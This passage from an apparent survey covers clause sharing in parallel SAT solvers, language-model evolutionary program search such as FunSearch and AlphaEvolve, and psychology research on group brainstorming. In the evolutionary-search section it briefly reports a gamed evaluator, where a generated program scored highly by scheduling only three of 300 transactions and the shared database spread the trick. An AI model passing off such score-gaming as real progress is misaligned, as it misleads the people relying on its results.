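Sharing clauses among varied solvers made little difference to the number of satisfiable problems they solved, but more than doubled the number of unsatisfiable ones. Only one solver has to get lucky to find a solution, while proving that none exists requires ruling out the whole search space, and every shared clause rules out part of it. At 3,072 cores, sharing also sped up satisfiable problems. MallobSat with sharing took about a quarter of the time limit to solve as many of them as it solved without sharing in the full time, and about a sixteenth for unsatisfiable problems.

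The success of identical solvers is more surprising, since 768 identical programs that don't communicate do the same work 768 times. With sharing, they receive clauses at slightly different moments, which leads them to make different guesses and learn different clauses. After a few seconds, their searches differ enough that they work almost as well as the varied solvers. Language model agents with identical instructions, however, tend to pursue the same few ideas even when they can communicate. SAT solvers have an advantage because each clause automatically excludes part of the search space, whereas an agent can read a note and still do much the same thing as its author.

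Schreiber and colleagues later removed most of the remaining variety and stopped having every solver preprocess the formula separately. Instead, one core simplified the formula while the others started searching, and the system gradually moved them to the simplified version. On 3,072 cores, this design solved 334 problems, and a mixture of three solvers solved 335. The mixture did better mainly on problems that suited methods the uniform design lacked, such as special reasoning about counting, so combining different kinds of reasoning can still help even when varying the settings no longer does.

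The benefit of sharing may be limited. Katsirelos and colleagues argued in 2013 that some steps in a typical proof have to come one after another, so extra solvers can't speed them up. Schreiber and Sanders reply that this assumes parallel solvers must reproduce a single solver's proof, when they may find a different one with fewer such bottlenecks.

Sharing also makes interruptions less harmful. In one test, the system ran on 1,536 cores but lost three quarters of them for 10 seconds out of every 20. It solved 171 unsatisfiable problems, as many as with a constant 768 cores and only two fewer than with a constant 1,536. A solver that runs only part of the time still contributes the clauses it has learned. On satisfiable problems, the part-time cores didn't help. Solvers could keep their memory while paused, so the test doesn't show how well workers would do if each started from nothing.

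### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual SAT Competition gives a more recent comparison. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by the research group behind MallobSat, gives these results for the winners:

| Track | Cores | Time limit per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

Mallob, the platform that includes MallobSat, won the parallel track, where the runner-up solved 282 problems. It was also the only qualified entrant in the cloud track. The cloud version could use five times as much computing time per problem as the parallel version. It solved only one more problem, but did so within a fifth of the waiting time.

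The comparison with the main track is uneven because solvers there must supply a certificate for each answer (SAT Competition, *Competition Tracks*), and the fast version of Mallob did not produce proofs. Better preprocessing may also explain part of the gain over other parallel solvers. *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026* (Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues, 2026) describes a new stage that breaks symmetries. Solvers work on the resulting formula as a separate task, which gradually takes over the cores. The main-track winner used the same symmetry-breaking tool.

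### Dividing the space in advance

Cube-and-conquer takes the opposite approach and divides the search space before the main search begins. For example, two variables have four combinations of true and false, so four workers could each search a separate region. In practice, a program examines the consequences of possible splits and produces a very large number of partial assignments, called cubes. Ordinary solvers then work on each cube separately. Because there are far more cubes than workers, an organiser can assign cubes at random and expect every worker to stay busy.

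Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used this method on a question that had been open for decades. Can the positive whole numbers be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*²? Let each number's variable be true if the number is in the first group. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the formula needs the two clauses

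(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

which together keep 3, 4 and 5 from all being in the same group. The formula contains two such clauses for every triple up to a chosen number. A division is possible up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825, so it is impossible for all whole numbers. The computation took about two days on 800 cores.

Heule and colleagues relied on splitting rules developed specially for this problem. On an unfamiliar formula, a bad split can produce two parts that are each as hard as the original, or one trivial part and one with nearly all the work. This matters a lot on varied problems. In the cloud track of the 2022 competition, MallobSat solved 341 problems and the cube-and-conquer solver Paracooba solved 221. Dividing the space in advance can work extremely well, but only if someone understands the problem well enough to choose the divisions.

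Cube-and-conquer makes the result easier to check. A proof has to show that the cubes cover the whole space and that each cube contains no solution. Heule and Biere's *Compositional Propositional Proofs* describes how to combine such proofs and check them in parallel. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a formally verified check of the Pythagorean result with a million cubes. Checking that the cubes covered the space took 12 minutes, while checking that they were all unsatisfiable took 2,608 days of computing time. The original proof was almost 200 terabytes, but Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct it.

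### One proof from many solvers

A satisfying assignment is easy to check, because anyone can put the values into the formula. An unsatisfiable result is harder to trust. A bug in one solver could produce a false clause, and sharing would spread it to all the others. Solvers can guard against this by logging how they derived each clause. Here is a very small proof from two solvers, A and B:

| Number | Clause | Source |
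|---|---|---|
| 1 | (not x or not y or z) | Original formula |
| 2 | (not x or not y or not z) | Original formula |
| 3 | (x) | Original formula |
| 4 | (y) | Original formula |
| 5 | (not x or not y) | Solver A, from 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Contradiction | Solver B, from 3, 4 and 5 |

To check clause 5, a checker assumes it is false, which makes x and y true. Clause 1 then requires z to be true, and clause 2 requires z to be false, so clause 5 must hold. The list of sources lets the checker go straight to the relevant clauses. But solver B's log alone isn't a complete proof, because its last step depends on a clause from solver A.

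One solution is to merge the logs. A method that Michaelson and colleagues introduced in 2023 works backwards from the contradiction and collects from each solver only the steps that the proof needs. This produces a single file that an ordinary checker can read. On 1,520 cores, however, assembling the file took about as long as solving the problem, and checking it took about twice as long.

A faster alternative is to check each clause as soon as a solver learns it. Every solver has its own checker, which marks each valid clause with a code that only the checkers can compute. When another solver imports the clause, that solver's checker confirms the code. This adds about 21% to the running time on non-trivial problems, but leaves no proof to examine later.

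Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026), in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving*, keep the proof in separate files and check them in parallel. Each solver logs the clauses it derives and those it imports. Its checker verifies the derivations, provisionally accepts the imports, and sends each import to the checker for the solver that produced it, which confirms that the clause is in its file. In the small example, solver A could give its clauses odd numbers and solver B even ones, so that each number identifies the producer.

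A clause may depend only on clauses with lower numbers. Without this rule, solver A could justify a false clause by citing one from solver B, which solver B had derived from solver A's false clause. Each file would look correct, but the argument would be circular.

On 3,072 cores, the median proof was about 130 gigabytes and the largest about two terabytes. Merged proofs, which leave out unnecessary steps, are much smaller. Solving the problem with the largest proof took 258 seconds, and checking the proof took another 127. The checking program has not yet been formally verified. Götz and colleagues estimate that on hard problems their method adds two to three times as much time as checking during the run does, so it mainly suits results that other people will want to check for themselves.

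## Shared program databases in evolutionary search with language models

SAT solvers can share dead ends because they can prove that no solution lies there. In most searches, workers can prove very little but can often measure how good an attempt is, and evolutionary program search relies on these measurements. A language model writes variations on earlier programs, an evaluator scores them, and a shared database keeps the good ones for later workers to vary again.

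Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch, the Google DeepMind system that most later ones build on. A person supplies the evaluator and a program with one function left open, and the search tries to improve that function by repeating five steps:

1. Sample. The software picks two earlier versions of the function from the database, favouring those with high scores.
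2. Prompt. It lists them from worse to better as version 0 and version 1, and adds the empty heading of version 2.
3. Write. The language model fills in version 2.
4. Evaluate. Another machine runs the program on test inputs and scores the results.
5. Store. If the program finished in time and gave valid output, the software adds it to the database. Otherwise, the software discards it.

In FunSearch, each call to the model is a worker that sees two programs, writes one and retains nothing. The database stores everything the search has achieved. A typical experiment ran 15 copies of the sampling software and 150 evaluators in parallel and produced about a million programs. In Ought's relays, the notes grew until reading them took a whole turn, but a FunSearch worker reads only two programs, however many the database holds.

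### One round with scores

One of FunSearch's test problems was bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin with enough space. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. The first-fit rule puts each item in the first bin with room, and best fit chooses the bin that will have the least space left.

Suppose each bin holds 10 units, and the evaluator uses two lists of items: 5, 7, 3, 5 and 6, 5, 2, 4, 3. The database contains first fit and best fit, and three workers receive both in their prompts:

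| Program | Bins for list 1 | Bins for list 2 | Total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 3 | 3 | 6 | Already in the database |
| Best fit | 2 | 3 | 5 | Already in the database |
| Worker 1: use a bin if the item fills it exactly, otherwise the emptiest bin with room | 2 | 2 | 4 | Stored |
| Worker 2: best fit with the variables renamed | 2 | 3 | 5 | Stored with best fit |
| Worker 3: puts the 7 on top of the first 5 | Invalid | – | – | Discarded |

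On the second list, best fit puts the 2 with the 6, which leaves a gap of two units that no later item can fill. Worker 1's rule puts the 2 with the 5, so the 4 and the 3 then fill both bins exactly.

FunSearch groups programs with the same scores on every input into a cluster, so Worker 2's copy joins best fit. The software first picks a cluster and then a program within it, favouring shorter ones. Even 100 copies of best fit would therefore not make a prompt more likely to contain best fit. If *s*ᵢ is the score of cluster *i*, the probability of picking it is

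e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*),

where the temperature *T* sets how strongly the software favours high scores. Let the score be minus the number of bins. With *T* = 1, the software picks Worker 1's rule 67% of the time, best fit 24% and first fit 9%. With *T* = 0.5, the shares are 87%, 12% and 2%. FunSearch lowers the temperature as programs accumulate, then raises it again and repeats the cycle.

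### How the database keeps variety

If all workers built on the same few top-scoring programs, the search could get stuck with programs that no small change improves. FunSearch therefore divides the database into islands, which develop separately. Every four hours, it deletes all programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each of those islands from the best program on a randomly chosen surviving island.

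These resets resemble the restarts that help with heavy-tailed running times, except that a reset island starts with one good program. The resets also reduce variety. When five of ten islands are reset, they copy programs from the five survivors, but on average they copy from only about 3.4 different ones.

Another method, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into a grid by their features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions program length and code complexity as possible features. Suppose one cell holds bin-packing programs of up to ten lines and another holds longer ones. A 30-line program that uses six bins can stay if no other long program uses fewer, even though a short one uses only four. The grid's usefulness depends on the choice of features, because a long program and a short one may implement the same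 idea.

Novelty filters reject a program that is too similar to one already in the database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention such a filter in ShinkaEvolve, an open system. Filtering can avoid evaluating near-copies, but similarity is hard to judge from the code. Worker 2's program looks different from best fit but behaves identically, while a one-line change from "less than" to "at most" might be the improvement the search is meant to find.

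### Cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions in each of *n* dimensions, chosen so that no three lie on a line (counting lines that leave one side of the grid and return on the other). The goal is to include as many points as possible. For the eight-dimensional grid, which has 6,561 points, FunSearch developed a function that gives every point a priority. A fixed routine then added points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. This produced a cap set of 512 points, larger than any previously known in eight dimensions.

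Only four of 140 experiments found it. At that rate, it would take about 24 complete experiments to have an even chance of success, so the result depended on independent attempts as well as on the database.

FunSearch also raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with the dimension, from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and noticed that it treated groups of three coordinates symmetrically. When they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, the bound rose to 2.2202. *X-evolve* (2025) reports a slightly better 2.2203, still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

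On bin packing, FunSearch found rules much like Worker 1's, which use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight. These are the percentages of bins used beyond a theoretical minimum:

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest standard problems | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Largest standard problems | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 100,000 items with sizes typical of scheduling | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

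FunSearch developed its rule using only problems of the smallest size, but the rule also worked on problems well beyond that size in the tests in the first two rows. The cap set result is now a poor test of new systems because, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) warns, any model trained since that result may have been trained on the winning program.

### AlphaEvolve and the 67 problems

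FunSearch changed one function of up to about 20 lines. Its successor, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), can edit hundreds of lines across a whole file. AlphaEvolve's prompts contain a program to improve, other programs as inspiration, and the results of running them. With stronger models and fuller prompts, it needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. Its database combines islands with a method like MAP-Elites.

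AlphaEvolve can also track several scores when only one matters, and Novikov and colleagues report that this often improves the score that matters. They suggest that programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently, so the model sees more variety. To save time, the evaluator starts with easy tests and runs harder ones only on programs that pass. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, each evaluation worker in the commercial version locks a program before scoring it, just as workers atomically claim tasks from a shared list.

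AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best general method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, extended the test of AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. The team also published the failures.

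For most problems, each program in the database was a search method rather than a direct description of a solution. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. One slow call to a language model could therefore start a fast search through millions of constructions. Early programs tended to make large changes, and later ones small refinements. A program may be useless when started from scratch, so the database has to pass on the best construction as well as the code.

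In a second mode, AlphaEvolve had to write one program that worked for every size of a problem. It did better when the researchers showed it solutions for small sizes only. One resulting construction was too complicated to analyse easily, but it led Tao to a simpler and better one.

### Open systems and results in 2026

Later systems have improved on several of AlphaEvolve's results, sometimes with much simpler methods. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, keep only the single best program, and AgentDiscover, by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, lets an agent decide what to read from the database. The last result in this table comes from the Station:

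| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Later result | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | Hill Sampling |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.38092 | 0.38077 | AgentDiscover |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5053 | 1.5027 | AgentDiscover |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 604 | The Station |

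The first three improvements are tiny, which may mean that these problems have little room left for improvement.

Several open systems follow AlphaEvolve's design more closely. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which uses islands, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Under matched conditions, it beat the open systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. During the search, EvoX also revises its rule for choosing programs.

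Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave five systems Claude Opus 5 and $100 each and compared how well they sped up a program for a simulated processor. AgentDiscover's program took 960 cycles, EvoX's 1,098, CORAL's 1,148, OpenEvolve's 1,174 and ShinkaEvolve's 1,187. Ahmed and colleagues report that the Organon agent beat its competitors on all ten tasks of a programming-contest benchmark.

Developers ran most of these comparisons themselves, often with one run per system. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) shows that a single run can mislead. On the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible, AdaEvolve had the best expected result from one run, but EvoX was ahead when the best of 40 runs was used.

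### What is lost without a database

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shared program database justifies its overhead. It analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks, using GPT-5-mini. For comparison, the same model wrote thousands of programs from the task description alone.

Each new program in the evolutionary systems took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent attempt. Much of the difference came from reading, since prompts contained earlier programs that grew longer during the run. Studies that allow both methods the same number of programs therefore give the evolutionary system about six times as many tokens. This table shows the evolutionary systems' best scores divided by those of independent attempts, so numbers above 1 favour evolution:

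| Task | Same number of programs | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling language model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal cost, the database made a large difference only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that a good solution to that problem can be improved many times, while on the other problems a new attempt is almost as good as an edit of an earlier one. Small differences can still matter in mathematics, where a new record may differ from the old one only in the fifth digit.

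The comparison probably underestimates what a longer search can do. The number of independent attempts limited the budget, so the comparison covered only about a fifth of the evolutionary programs. At that point, the evolutionary systems were still improving, while the independent attempts had almost stopped improving.

Oved and colleagues also had to remove false successes. One transaction program scored about five times as high as the independent attempts by scheduling only three of the 300 transactions. Independent workers can find such a trick too, but they can't pass it on. The shared database spread it, because workers kept receiving high-scoring programs that used it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

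### Keeping less, or choosing at random

Beck and colleagues tested how little information a search needs to keep. Their method, Hill Sampling, asks a model for up to 512 variations on the best program so far, then uses the highest-scoring one as the next starting point. On circle packing, it set its record in less than five hours and clearly beat a baseline that repeatedly edited the original program. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it did not differ significantly from that baseline and scored below AlphaEvolve.

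They also tried adding ways to encourage variety, combine programs and explore more, and found none of them necessary. But they used only three runs per method and a different model for each problem.

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, ran a much larger test, with 30 search methods, four models, three mathematical problems and 3.1 million model calls. Their baseline also built only on the best program so far. They then added OpenEvolve's components step by step:

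- Choosing from several of the best programs gave no significant improvement for any combination of model and problem.
- Choosing any earlier program 20% of the time, and the best one otherwise, did best overall. But after correction for the number of methods tested, its lead over the baseline was not significant.
- The complete OpenEvolve design, with a grid, extra programs in the prompt and islands, came last.

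Islands and grids may need longer runs to become useful. Each of these runs made between 160 and 1,600 model calls, while a FunSearch experiment made about a million and reset its islands every four hours. However, the study gave each system the same number of calls, not tokens, so OpenEvolve, which has longer prompts, used more compute and still came last.

Since no method was best everywhere, Gupta and colleagues started 12 runs with different methods and stopped the weakest early, keeping five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three quarters. This used as much compute as five complete runs and scored 85.8% on average, compared with 84.4% for five baseline runs and 82.5% for five runs of one method picked at random. The gain is small, but an organiser can get it without knowing in advance which method suits the problem.

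Choosing earlier programs by score may matter less than it seems. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave ShinkaEvolve and two simple methods $20 per problem. The first simple method, which made independent attempts, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems. The second, which showed the model programs chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous round, did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The second method still reuses earlier programs, so its success is evidence against the need for elaborate selection more than against the need for memory.

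Agents that can look up earlier work themselves may also not need a fixed sampling rule. CORAL gives coding agents ordinary files of attempts and notes. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report results, mostly from CORAL's developers, in which CORAL matched or beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on 11 tasks with the same model and at most 100 programs each. Spending wasn't equal in that comparison, and EvoX did better than CORAL on the processor task, where it was.

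### Weaker models and better instructions

A search with a weaker model can still be good value. On an autocorrelation problem, Georgiev and colleagues found that the cheaper of two models needed about twice as many calls, but its tokens cost only a fifteenth to a thirtieth as much. If calls to both models were about equally long, the search with the cheaper model cost roughly a tenth as much. On a harder problem about Nikodym sets, however, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions.

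Some searches that used only the strong model did worse than searches that occasionally used a cheaper one. Georgiev and colleagues think the cheaper model helped because its ideas were more varied, though worse on average. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the evidence that copies of one model propose similar ideas.

Changing the instructions sometimes had a larger effect than changing the search. AlphaEvolve found only weak Nikodym sets in two dimensions until the researchers told it that a certain smaller size was possible, without explaining how to reach it. Its results improved immediately and eventually reached that size. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached a known circle-packing record in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. Every worker receives the instructions, but a discovery in the database reaches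 only the workers whose prompts include it.

The definition of the problem can also limit every method equally. On one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods reached 0.3482, a much bigger improvement than any of them had made before.

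### What scores leave out

Worker 3's invalid program left no record in the bin-packing example, so another worker could make the same mistake in the next round. FunSearch can tolerate repeated mistakes when evaluation takes little compute, but they are more wasteful when the evaluator takes many hours or failures are common. In Oved and colleagues' experiment, 38% of independent attempts at the cloud task produced an error and no score.

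Other systems store more than programs and scores. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include what happened when a program ran, and Google's commercial version stores descriptive comments with the scores. AgentDiscover's database also links programs to ideas and lessons. But a valid program with a low score may come with no explanation, so a later worker can't tell whether the idea was bad or the code was slow.

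A low-scoring program can also be a useful first step. Suppose a new bin-packing program needs one more bin than the best program, but one further change would make it the best. If these are the only two clusters and *T* = 1, FunSearch's rule picks the new program 27% of the time, so a later worker will probably get a chance to make that change. If the new program needs five more bins, the rule picks it only 0.7% of the time. Hill Sampling would discard it in both cases. A separate island or grid cell might preserve it, but workers would still have no sign that it was promising.

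Some tree searches address this by judging a program partly by its descendants. Gupta and colleagues found that adding this kind of tree search helped in several cases, especially on the Heilbronn problem, but not consistently. The early step still gets no credit until a worker extends it successfully, so the first worker to return to it must do so by chance or on a hunch.

A score that measures partial progress can speed up the search. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, Georgiev and colleagues based the score on the distances between the cylinders instead of the more obvious count of how many touch, and AlphaEvolve found solutions faster. Moving two cylinders closer together does not raise the count until they meet. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems without a score that rises smoothly.

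Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because it is unclear how to score an unfinished proof. The Fermat agents on Prove2Me could partly avoid this problem because Lean could check each lemma separately, but the agents first had to think of lemmas worth proving.

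## Group brainstorming and crowd idea generation

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people propose more and better ideas together or alone. Most of these tests use questions such as how to reduce unemployment, so participants can't try out their ideas during the session.

Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, promoted brainstorming as a group method. Under its rules, participants produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, improve or combine earlier ones, and do not criticise. Osborn claimed in 1957 that under these rules "the average person can think up twice as many ideas" in a group as alone.

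Taylor, Berry and Block published the first test a year later. They gave the same three problems to 12 groups of four men and to 48 men who worked alone. They divided the 48 at random into 12 nominal groups, pooled the ideas within each, and counted repeated ideas once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real groups, roughly the reverse of Osborn's claim.

Diehl and Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, list 22 experiments comparing interacting groups with nominal groups. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference. The effect was also found among non-students. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, tested 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at one company,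 who also produced fewer ideas in groups.

Besides the number of ideas, an organiser might measure their average quality or the quality of the best one. A group with half as many ideas could still have the best. The early evidence on quality is hard to interpret. All six studies that added up the ratings of every idea favoured nominal groups, but such a total rises with the number of ideas. Studies that used average ratings or counted good ideas had inconsistent results.

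### Why groups have fewer ideas

Researchers had proposed three main explanations. Members may make less effort because nobody will know who contributed what (free riding). They may keep ideas to themselves for fear of what others will think. Or they may lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which psychologists call production blocking. Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

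The first, on free riding, had 48 school students brainstorm for 15 minutes about relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the experimenters to assess them individually, and others expected an assessment of their group's pooled ideas. An idea counted as good if it had the top rating for either originality or feasibility and at least the second-best rating for the other:

| Students worked | Expected assessment | Different ideas per four people | Good ideas |
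|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Pooled | 23.7 | 2.0 |
| Together | Individual | 32.3 | 3.0 |
| Alone | Pooled | 64.7 | 5.7 |
| Alone | Individual | 84.3 | 13.3 |

Individual assessment helped, but working alone made a much larger difference. Average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly, so the students working alone seem to have had more good ideas mainly because they had more ideas. Diehl and Stroebe then measured only quantity in their other three experiments.

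The second experiment showed that fear of judgment can reduce output. Students working alone averaged about 47 ideas per topic under ordinary conditions, but 26 when they thought judges were listening or other students would watch a recording.

If fear of evaluation explained the low output of real groups, adding judges should affect them less than nominal groups, because their members would already be holding back. In the third experiment, the threat of evaluation lowered the output of nominal groups from 92 ideas to 72 and that of real groups from 43.5 to 38. The effect was smaller in real groups, but the difference was not significant. With only two groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference. Overall, the nominal groups still produced about twice as many ideas as the real groups.

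The fourth experiment tested blocking by imposing it on people in separate rooms. Each person had a microphone and a panel with four lights, which showed who in the group of four was speaking. In two conditions, people could speak only when all the lights were off. In another, they had the same equipment but could ignore the lights.

| Condition | Had to wait for a turn | Heard the others | Different ideas per four people |
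|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary group | Yes | Yes | 55.7 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | Yes | 37.7 |
| Separate rooms | Yes | No | 45.7 |
| Separate rooms | No | No | 102.7 |
| Ordinary individual session | No | No | 106.0 |

Having to wait roughly halved the output and accounted for 96% of the variation between conditions. Each condition had only three groups of four, but the gap was large, and the remaining differences were not significant. Everyone in this experiment expected to be assessed individually, so free riding could still add to the loss in an ordinary meeting.

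A 1991 meta-analysis by Mullen, Johnson and Salas confirmed that real groups did worse in both quantity and quality than the same number of people working alone. The loss was greater in larger groups, with an experimenter in the room, and when people spoke into a tape recorder instead of writing. Mullen and his colleagues concluded that social explanations fitted this pattern much better than procedural ones such as blocking, in which people have to wait their turn to speak. Stroebe and Diehl disputed the analysis. Blocking would also predict greater losses in larger groups and when people speak, though it doesn't obviously explain why the experimenter's presence matters. Diehl and Stroebe's experiment is better evidence about the effect of waiting, because it changed the waiting directly, while the meta-analysis compared studies that differed in many ways.

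### What happens while people wait

Lack of speaking time doesn't explain the loss. In the fourth experiment, ordinary groups talked for only 73% of the session and often ran out of ideas before the end. Forgetting an idea because someone else is talking is a more plausible explanation, but people who had to wait did no better when they couldn't hear the others.

Diehl and Stroebe suggested two other possibilities. People can keep only a few ideas in mind, so holding on to one until their turn may prevent them from developing the next. Alternatively, a person working alone may feel obliged to fill the whole 15 minutes, while a group member can relax and let others talk.

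Later work supported an explanation based on memory. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, imposed delays on people working alone at computers. Long delays disrupted the organisation of their ideas, and unpredictable delays made their thinking less flexible. *How the group affects the mind* (2006) describes a model in which a person first recalls relevant knowledge and then uses it to produce ideas. Someone thinking about unemployment might remember a friend who shares a job, and then suggest shorter working weeks and part-time posts for parents. A long wait after the first suggestion can end that train of thought, so the person has to find a new starting point.

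In the same model, other people's ideas help a person recall knowledge they would not have thought of alone. A group could therefore do better than its members working separately if they could read one another's ideas without waiting.

### Writing instead of speaking

*Forget brainstorming* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a form of written brainstorming, or brainwriting, in which four people silently pass slips of paper around. Each person reads the ideas on a slip and adds another, and a slip with four ideas goes to the centre of the table. Participants then go to the corners of the room, recall as many of the ideas as they can, and write for another 15 minutes alone. In an experiment published in 2000, students who used brainwriting thought of more new uses for a paper clip than the same number of students working alone.

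Alternating between writing and reading may work better than doing both at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *There's a Better Way to Brainstorm* reports two small experiments that Paulus and colleagues ran with employees of a technology company. In the first, 57 employees wrote ideas both alone and in a group that passed slips around. Those who started in the group had 37% more ideas than those who started alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, some employees wrote alone for eight minutes at a time, with three-minute breaks to read one another's ideas. While writing, they produced ideas at a 71% higher rate than people who passed slips around continuously.

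That figure leaves out the time spent reading. If the comparison group could write throughout, the advantage per minute of the whole session was about 24%, since 1.71 × 8/11 = 1.24. Paulus and colleagues also measured only the number of ideas.

In electronic brainstorming, many people type ideas at once into a shared file, which they can scroll through at any time. Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues (1992), in *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size*, compared this with spoken brainstorming in groups of various sizes. Together, such experiments suggest that electronic groups overtake speaking groups at about four members, but overtake nominal groups only at about ten. *The Effects of Interaction Frequency on Electronic Brainstorming* puts the second threshold at about a dozen.

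Researchers dispute whether electronic brainstorming has an advantage over large nominal groups. Dennis and Valacich (1999), in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*, call the benefits illusory for small groups but clear for large ones. A reply, *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity*, argues that the evidence doesn't establish an advantage even for groups of nine or more. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed ways to overcome blocking and found that the most successful ones had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone.

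Avoiding duplicates may partly explain why a benefit would appear only in large groups. Suppose a question has 100 possible answers and each person working alone lists 20 of them at random. Four people make 80 entries, of which about 59 are different. Ten people make 200 entries, but only about 89 are different, so more than half of their work is repetition. A shared file lets people skip answers they have already seen, which saves more effort as the group grows.

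### How other people's ideas narrow the search

Reading the file can also lead people to think about the same things. In three experiments, Kohn and Smith (2010, *Collaborative fixation*) found that people who exchanged ideas explored fewer kinds of idea and made suggestions that conformed to what they had seen. The number of ideas didn't change, so counting only the ideas would have missed the effect.

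In one of these experiments, according to Mequoda's *Think Individually First, Then Brainstorm*, each participant exchanged messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner sent between one and 20 typical ideas from the most common categories. Participants who saw many of these ideas came up with ideas that were less novel and fell into fewer categories, but they explored those categories more deeply. A five-minute break with an unrelated task reduced the narrowing.

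These results are compatible with the memory model. Someone else's common idea brings to mind knowledge that most people would have used anyway, while an unusual one may lead to a new category. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective*, which uses computer simulations of memory, recommends mixing people with different backgrounds for a similar reason. It also recommends writing ideas down and alternating between solitary and group work.

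Seeing other people's ideas may help most when the task is to combine ideas rather than list more. The Psychologist describes an experiment by Kohn, Paulus and Choi in which people combined ideas supplied by the researchers. Judges rated groups' combinations as more novel and feasible than individuals' when the supplied ideas were rare, and as having more impact when the supplied ideas were common.

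### Finding the best idea

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that a company looking for a new product would rather have 99 bad ideas and one outstanding one than 100 merely good ones. They treat each idea as a random draw from a distribution of quality. The expected quality of the best idea then depends on the number of draws and the distribution's mean and spread.

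For example, suppose that ratings follow a normal distribution. A group begins with ten ideas, an average rating of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and can change one of these at a time:

| Change | Number of ideas | Average | Standard deviation | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Three times as many ideas | 30 | 5 | 1 | 7.0 |
| Better ideas on average | 10 | 5.5 | 1 | 7.0 |
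| More varied ideas | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 7.3 |

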